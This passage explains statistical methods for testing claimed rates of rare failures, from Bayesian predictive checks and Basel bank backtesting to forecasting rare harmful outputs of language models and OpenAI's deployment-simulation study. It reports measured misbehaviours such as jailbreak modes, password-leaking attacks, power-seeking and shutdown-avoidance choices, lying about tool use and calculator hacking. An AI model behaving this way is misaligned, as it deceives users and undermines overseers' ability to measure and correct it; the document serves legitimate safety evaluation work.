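weight of a candidate ≈ prior weight × e^(−n(d − d*))

where d is the candidate's distance from the truth and d* is the smallest distance in the family. (The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.) Only the difference between d and d* matters. If every candidate is terrible, d* is large, but it cancels out, and the analyst becomes just as confident as if the best candidate were true.

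With the fat-tailed losses above, the closest normal distribution is the one with the correct average and σ. After a million days, the analyst would report σ to within about 0.1%. By then the record would contain about 210 losses of more than 10σ, although under the fitted model a loss that large should occur only once in 10^20 years. The updating would not reveal this mismatch, because the analyst is using Bayes' rule only to compare normal distributions with one another.

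The posterior also doesn't have to settle on one hypothesis. Suppose an observer tosses a fair coin but allows only two hypotheses, that heads come up 25% of the time or 75%. Each head multiplies the odds for the 75% hypothesis by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, so the observer will favor one of the two false hypotheses with odds of around 10^47 to one. Much later, the tosses will come to favor the other hypothesis, and the observer will be just as sure of that one.

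### Checks that need no rival model

In *Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982), the statistician George Box divided inference into estimation and criticism. He thought Bayes' rule solved estimation completely and could help compare rival models. But it could not be used for the most essential part of criticism, which is checking whether the observed data are the kind the model would produce.

A predictive check asks this directly, by simulating data from the model and comparing them with the record. Suppose an AI system runs a million times a week for 50 weeks. Its evaluators rated a certain failure at about 1 in 100 million runs, so the expected count was 0.5. They were unsure of the exact rate, and expressed this with an exponential distribution around that mean, in which higher rates are progressively less plausible. The system then failed ten times, five of them in a single week. The check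 runs as follows:

1. Choose a statistic, here the total number of failures.
2. Draw a failure rate from the evaluators' distribution.
3. Simulate 50 weeks at that rate and record the total.
4. Repeat many times and find the share of simulated totals that are ten or more.

The probability here is exactly (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. (If the evaluators had claimed to know the rate exactly, it would have been about 1 in 6 billion.) This is a prior predictive check, the kind Box advocated in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). It tests the rating together with the assumptions that the rate was constant and the failures were independent.

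To test those assumptions without the rating, evaluators can estimate the rate from the record and then simulate new records. Rubin (1984) formalized this method, the posterior predictive check, in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*. Step 2 now uses rates that remain plausible after ten failures, and a better statistic is the number of failures in the worst week. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, about 1 in 2,700 simulated records has a week with five or more failures. No constant rate with independent failures fits this record well, so the low rate was only part of the problem.

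Prior and posterior predictive checks can disagree. In *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (1996), Gelman, Meng and Stern imagine 100 measurements that average 5.1, with a largest value of 8.1, and a deliberately vague prior that allows averages between −100,000 and 100,000. A prior check flags the data as extraordinary, because the prior implied values in the tens of thousands. A posterior check gives an unremarkable p-value of 15%. They prefer the second result, since nobody took that prior seriously. That reason doesn't apply to a safety rating, where the prior is the claim that people want to test.

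When a prior check fails, evaluators will want to know whether the rating or the rest of the model is to blame. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, credit Evans and Moshonov with using prior checks to find this kind of conflict between prior and data. For a count of failures, evaluators can test the two parts separately. Given a total of ten failures, the probability of any arrangement over the weeks does not depend on the rate, so evaluators can test the arrangement first and then compare the total with the rating. Here the arrangement fails its test, with a probability of about 1 in 27,000. If the bad week turns out to be one event with five consequences, there were six events in total, and the chance of six or more under the rating is 1 in 729, which is still evidence against the rating but much weaker than it first appeared.

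Another way to raise an alarm is to include a catch-all hypothesis, the "none of these" from the shuttle case. Gelman and Shalizi warn that this is more than a small technical fix, because someone has to say how probable the data are if none of the models is right. Suppose the evaluators give the catch-all a 1% chance. If every total from 0 to 99 is equally likely under it, ten failures shift the odds to about 9 to 1 in its favour. If the range is 0 to 9,999 instead, the odds still favour the original model by about 11 to 1, and nobody has a good reason to prefer one range to the other.

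Predictive checks avoid this problem because they don't need an alternative model. Gelman, Meng and Stern argue that one can reject a model without a replacement, just as a consumer can refuse a defective product even when the shop has no other, though some statisticians disagree. It seems right that an evaluator can likewise withdraw a safety rating of "1 in 100 million" without yet knowing what should replace it.

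### Does a posterior check use the data twice?

The worst-week check used the same record to estimate the rate and to test the result. Bayarri and Berger (2000), in *P Values for Composite Null Models*, call this apparent double use the main weakness of posterior checks. A model may resemble the data simply because it was fitted to them.

An evaluator who tested a rating by the total number of failures would never find anything wrong with it. If they fit a rate to ten failures, 59% of simulated records contain ten or more. If they fit it to 1,000 failures, 51% contain 1,000 or more.

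Even sensible posterior checks tend to be too lenient. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura showed that when the model is right, the probabilities they give often bunch around 50% instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 100%, so small values are rarer than they should be. The posterior check was also lenient in the worst-week example, where it gave 1 in 2,700, while the test that took the total as given, and so had no rate to estimate, gave 1 in 27,000.

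Gelman (2010) denies that the check uses the data twice, since the calculation conditions on the data exactly once. A result of 40% means that, if the model is right, a repetition tomorrow has a 40% chance of giving a larger value. In *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values* (2013), he argues that a check which almost never rejects can be the correct one. If the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100, a measurement of 500 is very surprising. But the updated estimate is 499.95, which is a good estimate, so the fitted model should pass a check of how well it matches the average.

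He also gives an example where the check is useless. A statistician wants to test whether 1,000 values are symmetric, but 990 of them are missing and the statistician lets the model fill them in. The check then mostly compares the model with itself. A developer who reviewed 1% of conversations and let a model estimate the rest would have the same problem.

Gelman's defence applies to people who plan to use the fitted model in future, but not to a rating issued before the record began, which needs a prior check. For the rest of the model, the cleanest solution is to fit it to one part of the data and test it on another. Moran and colleagues tried this on a simulated regression with 100 coefficients and 50 observations, and their check rejected overfitted models that the posterior check had passed. Li and Huggins independently proposed the same method in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split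 Predictive Checks* (2022).

Splitting the failures into one set for fitting the statistical model and another for testing it leaves a smaller sample for each, which is a problem when there are only ten failures. If the system is already in use, though, the evaluators can stop changing the model today and compare its predictions with the failures that occur over the next six months.

### Five exceptions and ten: the Basel rule

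Bank regulators use a much simpler check, and they have attached consequences to it. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, asks banks that use their own risk models to state a daily loss they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. If the model is right, a bank should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, which is about a year.

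The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the results into three zones. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and the multiplier that helps set its required capital stays at 1.5. With five to nine exceptions, the bank is in the amber zone, and the multiplier rises in steps from 1.70 to 1.92. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2 and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

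The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* publishes the error rates behind these thresholds, assuming independent days:

| True share of days over the limit | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model will land in the amber zone or worse about one year in nine, but will almost never reach red. A model whose losses exceed the limit twice as often as they should will still land in the green zone 44% of the time. The Committee concluded that no single threshold could keep the risks of rejecting accurate models and accepting inaccurate ones both low, so it set two. Five exceptions are only about 2.6 times as probable at a true rate of 2% as at 1%. The penalty for five is mild because this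 is weak evidence that a model is wrong.

The current version took effect in January 2022. Banks must count exceptions using both their actual results and the results they would have had with unchanged positions, and the larger count applies. A day with missing figures normally counts as an exception, and banks must document and explain every exception. Trading desks face a separate test, and lose the use of their model after more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% limit or more than 30 at a 2.5% limit. National regulators must put these rules into force, and Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes the result across the EU, the UK and the US as fragmented.

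The test would usually have missed the problem of August 2007. Suppose a bank assumes a normal distribution with the correct σ, but its losses follow the fat-tailed distribution in the first table. Losses will exceed the 1% limit on about 1.4% of days, so the bank can expect 3.4 exceptions a year instead of 2.5. It will be in the green zone in about 74% of years, even though its estimate of the probability of a 25σ day is wrong by a factor of more than 10^130. The test also ignores the size of a loss, so a bank with four 25σ days in a year and no other exceptions would stay green.

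Regulators have partly addressed this problem by basing capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the days beyond a limit, instead of on the loss limit alone. Basel Committee (2020) rules require banks to calibrate expected shortfall to a period of market stress. The measure reflects how large those losses are, but banks still have to estimate it from a model and a limited number of bad days.

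### Runs of exceptions, and daily inspection

Counting exceptions also ignores their order. Four exceptions on consecutive days get the same green light as four spread over the year, even though they suggest a common cause. If four exceptions in 250 days are independent, the chance that they all fall on consecutive days is 247 divided by the number of ways to choose four days from 250, or about 1 in 643,000. The chance that any two of the four fall on adjacent days is less than 5%.

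The economist Peter Christoffersen introduced a standard test for clustering that compares how often exceptions follow an exception with how often they follow an ordinary day. If they follow an exception much more often, they are not independent, whatever their overall rate. A bank with clustered exceptions may have a loss limit that is right on average but far too low in a crisis.

A second weakness of a fixed count is that people check the results before the 250 days are up. If a supervisor runs an ordinary 5% significance test every evening and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm grows with each test and eventually approaches certainty. Sequential tests solve this problem by keeping a running score.

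The supervisor can test a 1% limit against a suspected true rate of 4% by keeping a score that starts at 1. Each exception multiplies the score by 4 (0.04/0.01), and each ordinary day multiplies it by about 0.97 (0.96/0.99). If the 1% rate is correct, the average daily multiplier is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × (0.96/0.99) = 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a score with this property, starting at 1 and never negative, has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The supervisor can therefore check the score every day indefinitely and raise the alarm at 20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

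Three exceptions in a row at the start would take the score to 64. Four exceptions would raise the alarm if they all came within the first 86 days. The guarantee holds only if the chance of an exception is at most 1% each day, given everything that has happened so far. An average of 1% isn't enough, so an alarm may indicate clustering instead of a higher average rate.

The method can be slow to detect a change in a system, because clean days lower the score. After 250 clean days the score is about 0.0005, and it would then take eight exceptions in quick succession to reach 20. Supervisors can restart the score at fixed times, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm, so they have to divide the 5% false-alarm limit among the restarts.

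### What an AI evaluator would need

The Basel thresholds work for much rarer events with almost no adjustment, because they depend mainly on the expected number of events. An AI system rated at one failure in a million runs is expected to fail 2.5 times in 2.5 million runs. If the rating is right and the failures are independent, the chance of five or more failures is 10.9% and the chance of ten or more is about 0.03%. The system's evaluators could promise in advance to investigate at five failures and withdraw the rating at ten.

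Evaluators will rarely have enough runs before release. After release, a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day completes 2.5 million runs in less than four minutes, and the main difficulty is recognising the failures. A bank works out its profit or loss every day, but an AI developer may learn of a bad answer only if a user complains or a detector flags it. If the detector catches one failure in five, a system that fails at five times its rated frequency will have about 2.5 detected failures per 2.5 million runs, which is what the rating predicts. Evaluators would have to measure what share of failures their detector misses, for instance by having people read a random sample of conversations, and correct the count.

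They could also adapt the rule on missing figures by counting a lost log or an unexplained gap in monitoring as an exception, which would remove any advantage in not looking. It would be absurd to count every unread conversation as a failure.

For the clustering test, evaluators need the date, software version and conditions of each failure. They should decide how to group the failures before seeing the data, since anyone who tries enough groupings will find a cluster.

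Banks can test a 1% limit because ordinary bad days are common, and an AI developer could likewise count minor failures to get a usable estimate of their rate. But passing that test would not support a rating for catastrophic failures, just as a green light on the banks' test did not support the normal distribution at 25σ. To estimate the rate of catastrophic failures from minor ones, the developer has to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, as Anthropic does when it extrapolates from small tests.

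Finally, someone other than the developer should apply the consequences. A bank with ten exceptions can offer explanations, and some may be good, but the bank does not decide whether ten is too many.

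## Forecasting rare language-model failures from small tests

In February 2025 Anthropic published its method for forecasting rare failures from small tests. The method explicitly assumes a particular shape for the tail of the distribution, and the researchers checked its forecasts against much larger samples. Later researchers have worked out when that assumption fails, which helps evaluators decide what to conclude when a model fails more often than its developer forecast.

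### Rare queries and rare outputs

A language model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far, so the same query can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Anthropic uses the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a single answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour.

A failure can be rare in two different ways. Suppose a model fails once in a million queries overall. One query in 500,000 might have an elicitation probability of 50% while all the others are harmless, or every query might have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so a count of failures can't distinguish them.

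Running a failed query again usually shows whether the query or only the output was rare. A rare but dangerous query will fail about half the time, and anyone who knows it can cause the failure at will. If the query was ordinary and only the output was rare, the model will almost certainly answer properly on the second attempt, and the developer may wrongly dismiss the report as impossible to reproduce. Testers need a wide variety of queries to find the rare dangerous ones, and many answers to the same query to find rare outputs.

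### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Anthropic's method measures the elicitation probability of each test query, then extrapolates to queries rarer than any in the test. It has five steps:

1. Draw a set of test queries, say 1,000, from the same distribution as the queries the model will meet in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many answers or, if the behaviour is one fixed output, by computing its probability directly from the model.
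3. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds, and turn that score back into a probability.

The last step uses two formulas:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

Extending the line never produces an impossible result, because the score can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a large sample approaches one of three standard shapes. Anthropic assumes the Gumbel shape, which makes the line straight.

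In practice, the assumption means that −log p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the fitted line puts the top 1 in 100 queries at an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the top 1 in 1,000 at 10^−4. (This corresponds to a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5.) The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the forecast is that it will keep shrinking by a third:

| Riskiest query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
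|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 1 in 2.2 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure, but the forecast implies that the riskiest of 100,000 queries will fail about once in 60 attempts. The forecast is sensitive to the few scores it is based on. If the line had put the failure rate for the riskiest of 1,000 queries at 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 would have been 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60.

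Anthropic uses the same line to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. It also forecasts the chance of at least one failure when the model answers n queries once each, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With enough queries, that chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic's main experiments concerned instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers computed the probability that a model would respond to each query with a particular harmful sentence or keyword. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models and the base models behind them.

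The baseline method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, so it in effect predicted the worst queries from typical ones. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Anthropic's method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
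| Chance of any failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 1.7 and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method usually works well, but occasionally a forecast is badly wrong, and a developer can't tell beforehand which one it will be.

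The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. Anthropic's method underestimated the risk from the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

A second set of experiments used 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that a business gives a model before users arrive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself. The forecast probabilities had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The difference was smaller on questions where no tested prompt had raised the model's probability of choosing that option above 50%, which are the cases a developer would most want to forecast. The average error there was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

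Fixed sentences are a crude proxy for harmful answers because the same instructions can be worded in many ways. So Anthropic also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searching them for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the model would fail on the riskiest query more than half the time.

None of these deployments was more than about three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Nobody has checked whether the line holds from 1,000 queries to a billion, a range of six orders of magnitude, though Anthropic expects the method to reach billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. The experiments also drew evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution and assumed that attackers don't adapt to the model.

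### Why forecasts run high, and when they fall far short

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of this forecast into parts. For the riskiest query in use, and leaving out a remainder that is small for some tails but not all,

forecast score − actual score ≈ T + C − G

T, the rank term, is noise from the limited sample. Its distribution is the same for every model except for its scale. With ten fitted scores, its average is positive, so it pushes forecasts up. This happens because the method slightly underestimates how rare the top scores are. In a test of 1,000 queries, it treats the highest score as one that 1 query in 1,001 would reach, but on average (taken on a log scale) that score is a 1-in-1,780 event. The tenth-highest score is barely affected, because the method places it at 1 in 100 and its average is about 1 in 105. The fitted line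 therefore reaches the top score too soon, so it is too steep and overshoots when extended.

Anthropic's results fit this account. About two-thirds of its forecasts for the riskiest query were at or above the actual value. When it used forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, the forecasts tended to be too high, especially over longer extrapolations.

C, the curvature term, depends on whether the tail is straight. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

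The occupancy term, G, arises when the test misses a mode, which is a distinct kind of query with its own elicitation probabilities, such as a particular style of jailbreak. If a high-risk mode is rare enough to be absent from the test but common enough to appear in use, the line describes only the other queries. G can only make the forecast too low, and it has no upper limit.

Missing a mode is easy. If a mode makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance that it is absent from M test queries and present among N queries in use is

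(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If a failure mode occurs in one query in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that it will be absent from a test of 1,000 queries but appear in a deployment of 90,000. A larger test helps only with the more common modes. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably not include it, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include it about a hundred times.

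Their evidence from real users is less comforting than Anthropic's. They took prompts that the WildChat collection of chatbot conversations marks as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. So the upward bias of the rank term does not guarantee a cautious forecast. A likely reason the results differ is that Anthropic generated all its queries about a substance with one model and one instruction, which would produce fewer unusual kinds of query than thousands of strangers would.

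### What failures above the forecast suggest

The example in the first table shows how a mode missing from the test would change the number of failures later recorded. Under the fitted line, 100,000 queries answered once each should produce about 0.13 failures. Suppose that one query in 10,000 belongs to a mode with an elicitation probability of 50%, and that the test happened to include no queries from that mode. About ten of the 100,000 queries will come from the mode, and about five of those will produce failures. If the forecast were right, the chance of five or more failures would be about 1 in 3 million.

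A failure count far above the forecast suggests that the small test missed a failure mode, but evaluators should first allow for the forecast's ordinary errors. Between 14% and 28% of Anthropic's forecasts of the riskiest query were wrong by more than a factor of ten, even though the test queries and the forecast queries came from the same distribution. A tenfold excess is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause, but a thousandfold excess is hard to explain by noise in the ten scores used to make the forecast.

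Evaluators can learn more from the failed queries themselves than from how many there were. If the test missed a mode, the failures should share a trick, a topic, a format or some other feature, and their elicitation probabilities should be far above any in the test, with few queries in between. If the tail was merely heavier than the fitted line, the failures should be varied, and their elicitation probabilities should rise continuously from those in the test. Measuring these probabilities takes little compute compared with the original test, because the failed queries fail often.

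A test can miss a mode through bad luck in sampling or because the testers' source of queries never contained it. The second case is distribution shift, where ε is zero in the formula's first factor but not in its second. Checking that the test queries resemble real ones overall won't rule it out. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount on the one-in-N query, provided N is large enough. A developer whose test set matches its traffic in topic, length and language can still know very little about the worst query.

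### Training a model to fail predictably

No forecaster can predict a mode from queries that carry no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model, so that its worst queries lie on the line that its ordinary ones suggest. During training they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, make the forecast from the first, and penalise the squared errors on the highest scores in the second:

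loss = Σ wⱼ × (forecast score at rank j − actual score at rank j)²

The weights wⱼ give equal importance to each order of magnitude of extrapolation. A model could become more predictable by becoming uniformly worse. In one run without protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores any part of the training signal that would raise a query's risk.

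They tested it in two settings built to have a missing mode. In the first, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the attacks were of an especially strong kind, so a test of 44 attacks contained none of them about 87% of the time, while the 891 attacks in the simulated deployment usually contained at least one. On passwords the model had not trained on, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to leak less, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, achieved less than a factor of 6. (An earlier version of the paper credited the first alternative with about 16, because of a mistake in computing its forecasts.)

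In the second setting, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. The method cut the error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training for higher reward, which cut it by a factor of 15. With a correction fitted to each model's forecasts, the factors were 52 for the method and 26 for ordinary training.

It is doubtful that this would help with real deployments, because the training needs examples of the rare mode, and a developer who has them can already test for it. Using it for known kinds of attack whose frequency varies is more realistic, and a gentler version of the training did improve forecasts on 33 of 40 held-out sets of toxic WildChat prompts. Training on a risk score can also make the score less reliable as a measure, for instance if the model learns to leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum looked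 for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger password models and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

### Estimating rare outputs by importance sampling

Anthropic's method needs an elicitation probability for every test query. If a query elicits a failure only once in 10,000 attempts, measuring that probability takes many samples, and a small test can easily miss the failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer, but 74% of them got at least one harmful answer when 10,000 answers were sampled for each. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

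The automated judge that classified the answers may have added false alarms, the same problem as with OpenAI's detector. Wrongly flagging one in 10,000 answers would be enough to flag 63% of safe queries. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but the large differences between models suggest that false alarms can't explain most of the result.

To avoid sampling 10,000 answers, they use importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes harmful answers common. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

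estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(answer) / q(answer)] × h(answer)

Here k is the number of samples, p and q are the answer's probabilities under the original and unsafe models, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers sampled from the original model would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

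The ratio varies across real answers, and the estimate becomes unstable when a few answers count far more than the rest. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the unsafe model with the original, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and overall they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

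Importance sampling can also miss a failure mode if the unsafe model rarely produces it. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri (2026), *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, gives the example of a model that calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million conversations and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. If the unsafe version says "numbskull" constantly and "buffoon" almost never, an evaluator who relies on it will estimate the rate of insults at about one in a million, which is eleven times too low. The comment is about the post's method, which mixes a safe and an unsafe model in varying proportions and extrapolates the failure rate to the safe one. Importance sampling with a few hundred samples would usually make the same error.

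Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead train the unsafe version's weights, with a penalty for concentrating on a few easily found failures. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training. They tested it in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, on artificial events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the appearance of certain tokens.

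Other methods don't need an unsafe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort towards partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrow a technique from statistical physics. They cut an existing answer at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours extreme answers. The accepted answers follow a tilted distribution, proportional to e^(−λφ) times the original probability, where φ measures the property of interest and λ sets the strength of the tilt. They can then combine runs at several strengths to undo the tilt and recover the original probabilities.

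They tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. They could measure probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could with the same number of generated tokens. They also found that many of the extreme answers were one syllable repeated dozens of times, and that the model gave these answers surprisingly high probability. But small edits rarely turn one kind of answer into a completely different one, and when Yang and colleagues tried the technique on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none of them.

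Schwarzer and Niekum object to any method that makes failures common in order to count them, because severe failures could do damage even during an evaluation. This objection is somewhat persuasive for an agent with access to real systems, but much less so for a chatbot whose answers nobody outside the laboratory reads.

Even a perfect estimate of how often one query produces a harmful answer is a poor guide to similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. Evaluators therefore have to sample both queries and outputs.

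Angell and colleagues used risk estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easy test, however, because they split the requests at random, which left some version of nearly every request in both groups. The 30% was therefore very unlikely to miss a failure mode that appeared in the 70%.

### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

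Which of these estimators is best depends on how one measures their errors. Absolute error is almost useless, because an estimate of zero for a true probability of one in a million is off by only 0.000001. In Anthropic's test on the riskiest query, the average absolute errors were all below 0.02, while the log errors were 1.7 and 2.4 orders of magnitude. But log error is infinite when the estimate is zero, and some estimators often return zero.

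Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets evaluators choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

A small ε keeps the penalty finite, and α sets the asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates. The penalty is then rescaled so that it is about the same for a given relative error at every level of rarity. If ε is ignored, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both receive a penalty of 2.96 when α is 1.5. When α is 2, the penalty is 1.40 for the overestimate and 6.70 for the underestimate, nearly five times as much. The true probability gets the lowest penalty at every setting, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate.

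Parulekar and Liu compared estimators on a benchmark of rare queries, where the task is to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. The true probabilities, measured by running small models on about 4.3 billion inputs, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, their own estimator beat the best existing one on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized more heavily (α = 2), the older estimator did better because it tends to overestimate. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none for the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero.

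When a supposedly rare failure recurs, evaluators should check whether the method used to estimate its frequency tends to overestimate or underestimate. Failures at ten times the estimated rate are more surprising if the method usually overestimates than if it often returns zero when its search finds nothing. In the second case, the low estimate may mean only that the search failed.

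## OpenAI's advance predictions of misbehaviour rates, checked after release

Researchers checked the forecasting methods above against larger samples of queries, but not against what a model did after its release. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compares forecasts of how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave with the rates in real traffic after release. Each forecast is a rate per reply for a defined failure, so real traffic can show whether it was wrong.

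### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. It reuses conversations that people had with an older model:

1. Take a random sample of recent user messages, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Remove the older model's reply and have the new model write one instead.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another model grade each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour, and freeze the resulting rates as the forecast.
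5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

There is no extrapolation here, unlike in Anthropic's method. If the graders flag 20 of 200,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers forecast rates for 20 categories of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the other nine covered forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The researchers also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose real rates were already available.

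Even for GPT-5.4, the published comparison uses forecasts filed after the model's release. The researchers filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed the second set, the one used in the comparison, on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

### Three hypotheses

The researchers preregistered three hypotheses, filing them before seeing the results. The table shows some of the underlying rates per 100,000 replies.

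| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI expected simulation to beat the simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, but it did not. On a score based on how probable each forecast made the real counts, simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur 66% of the time.

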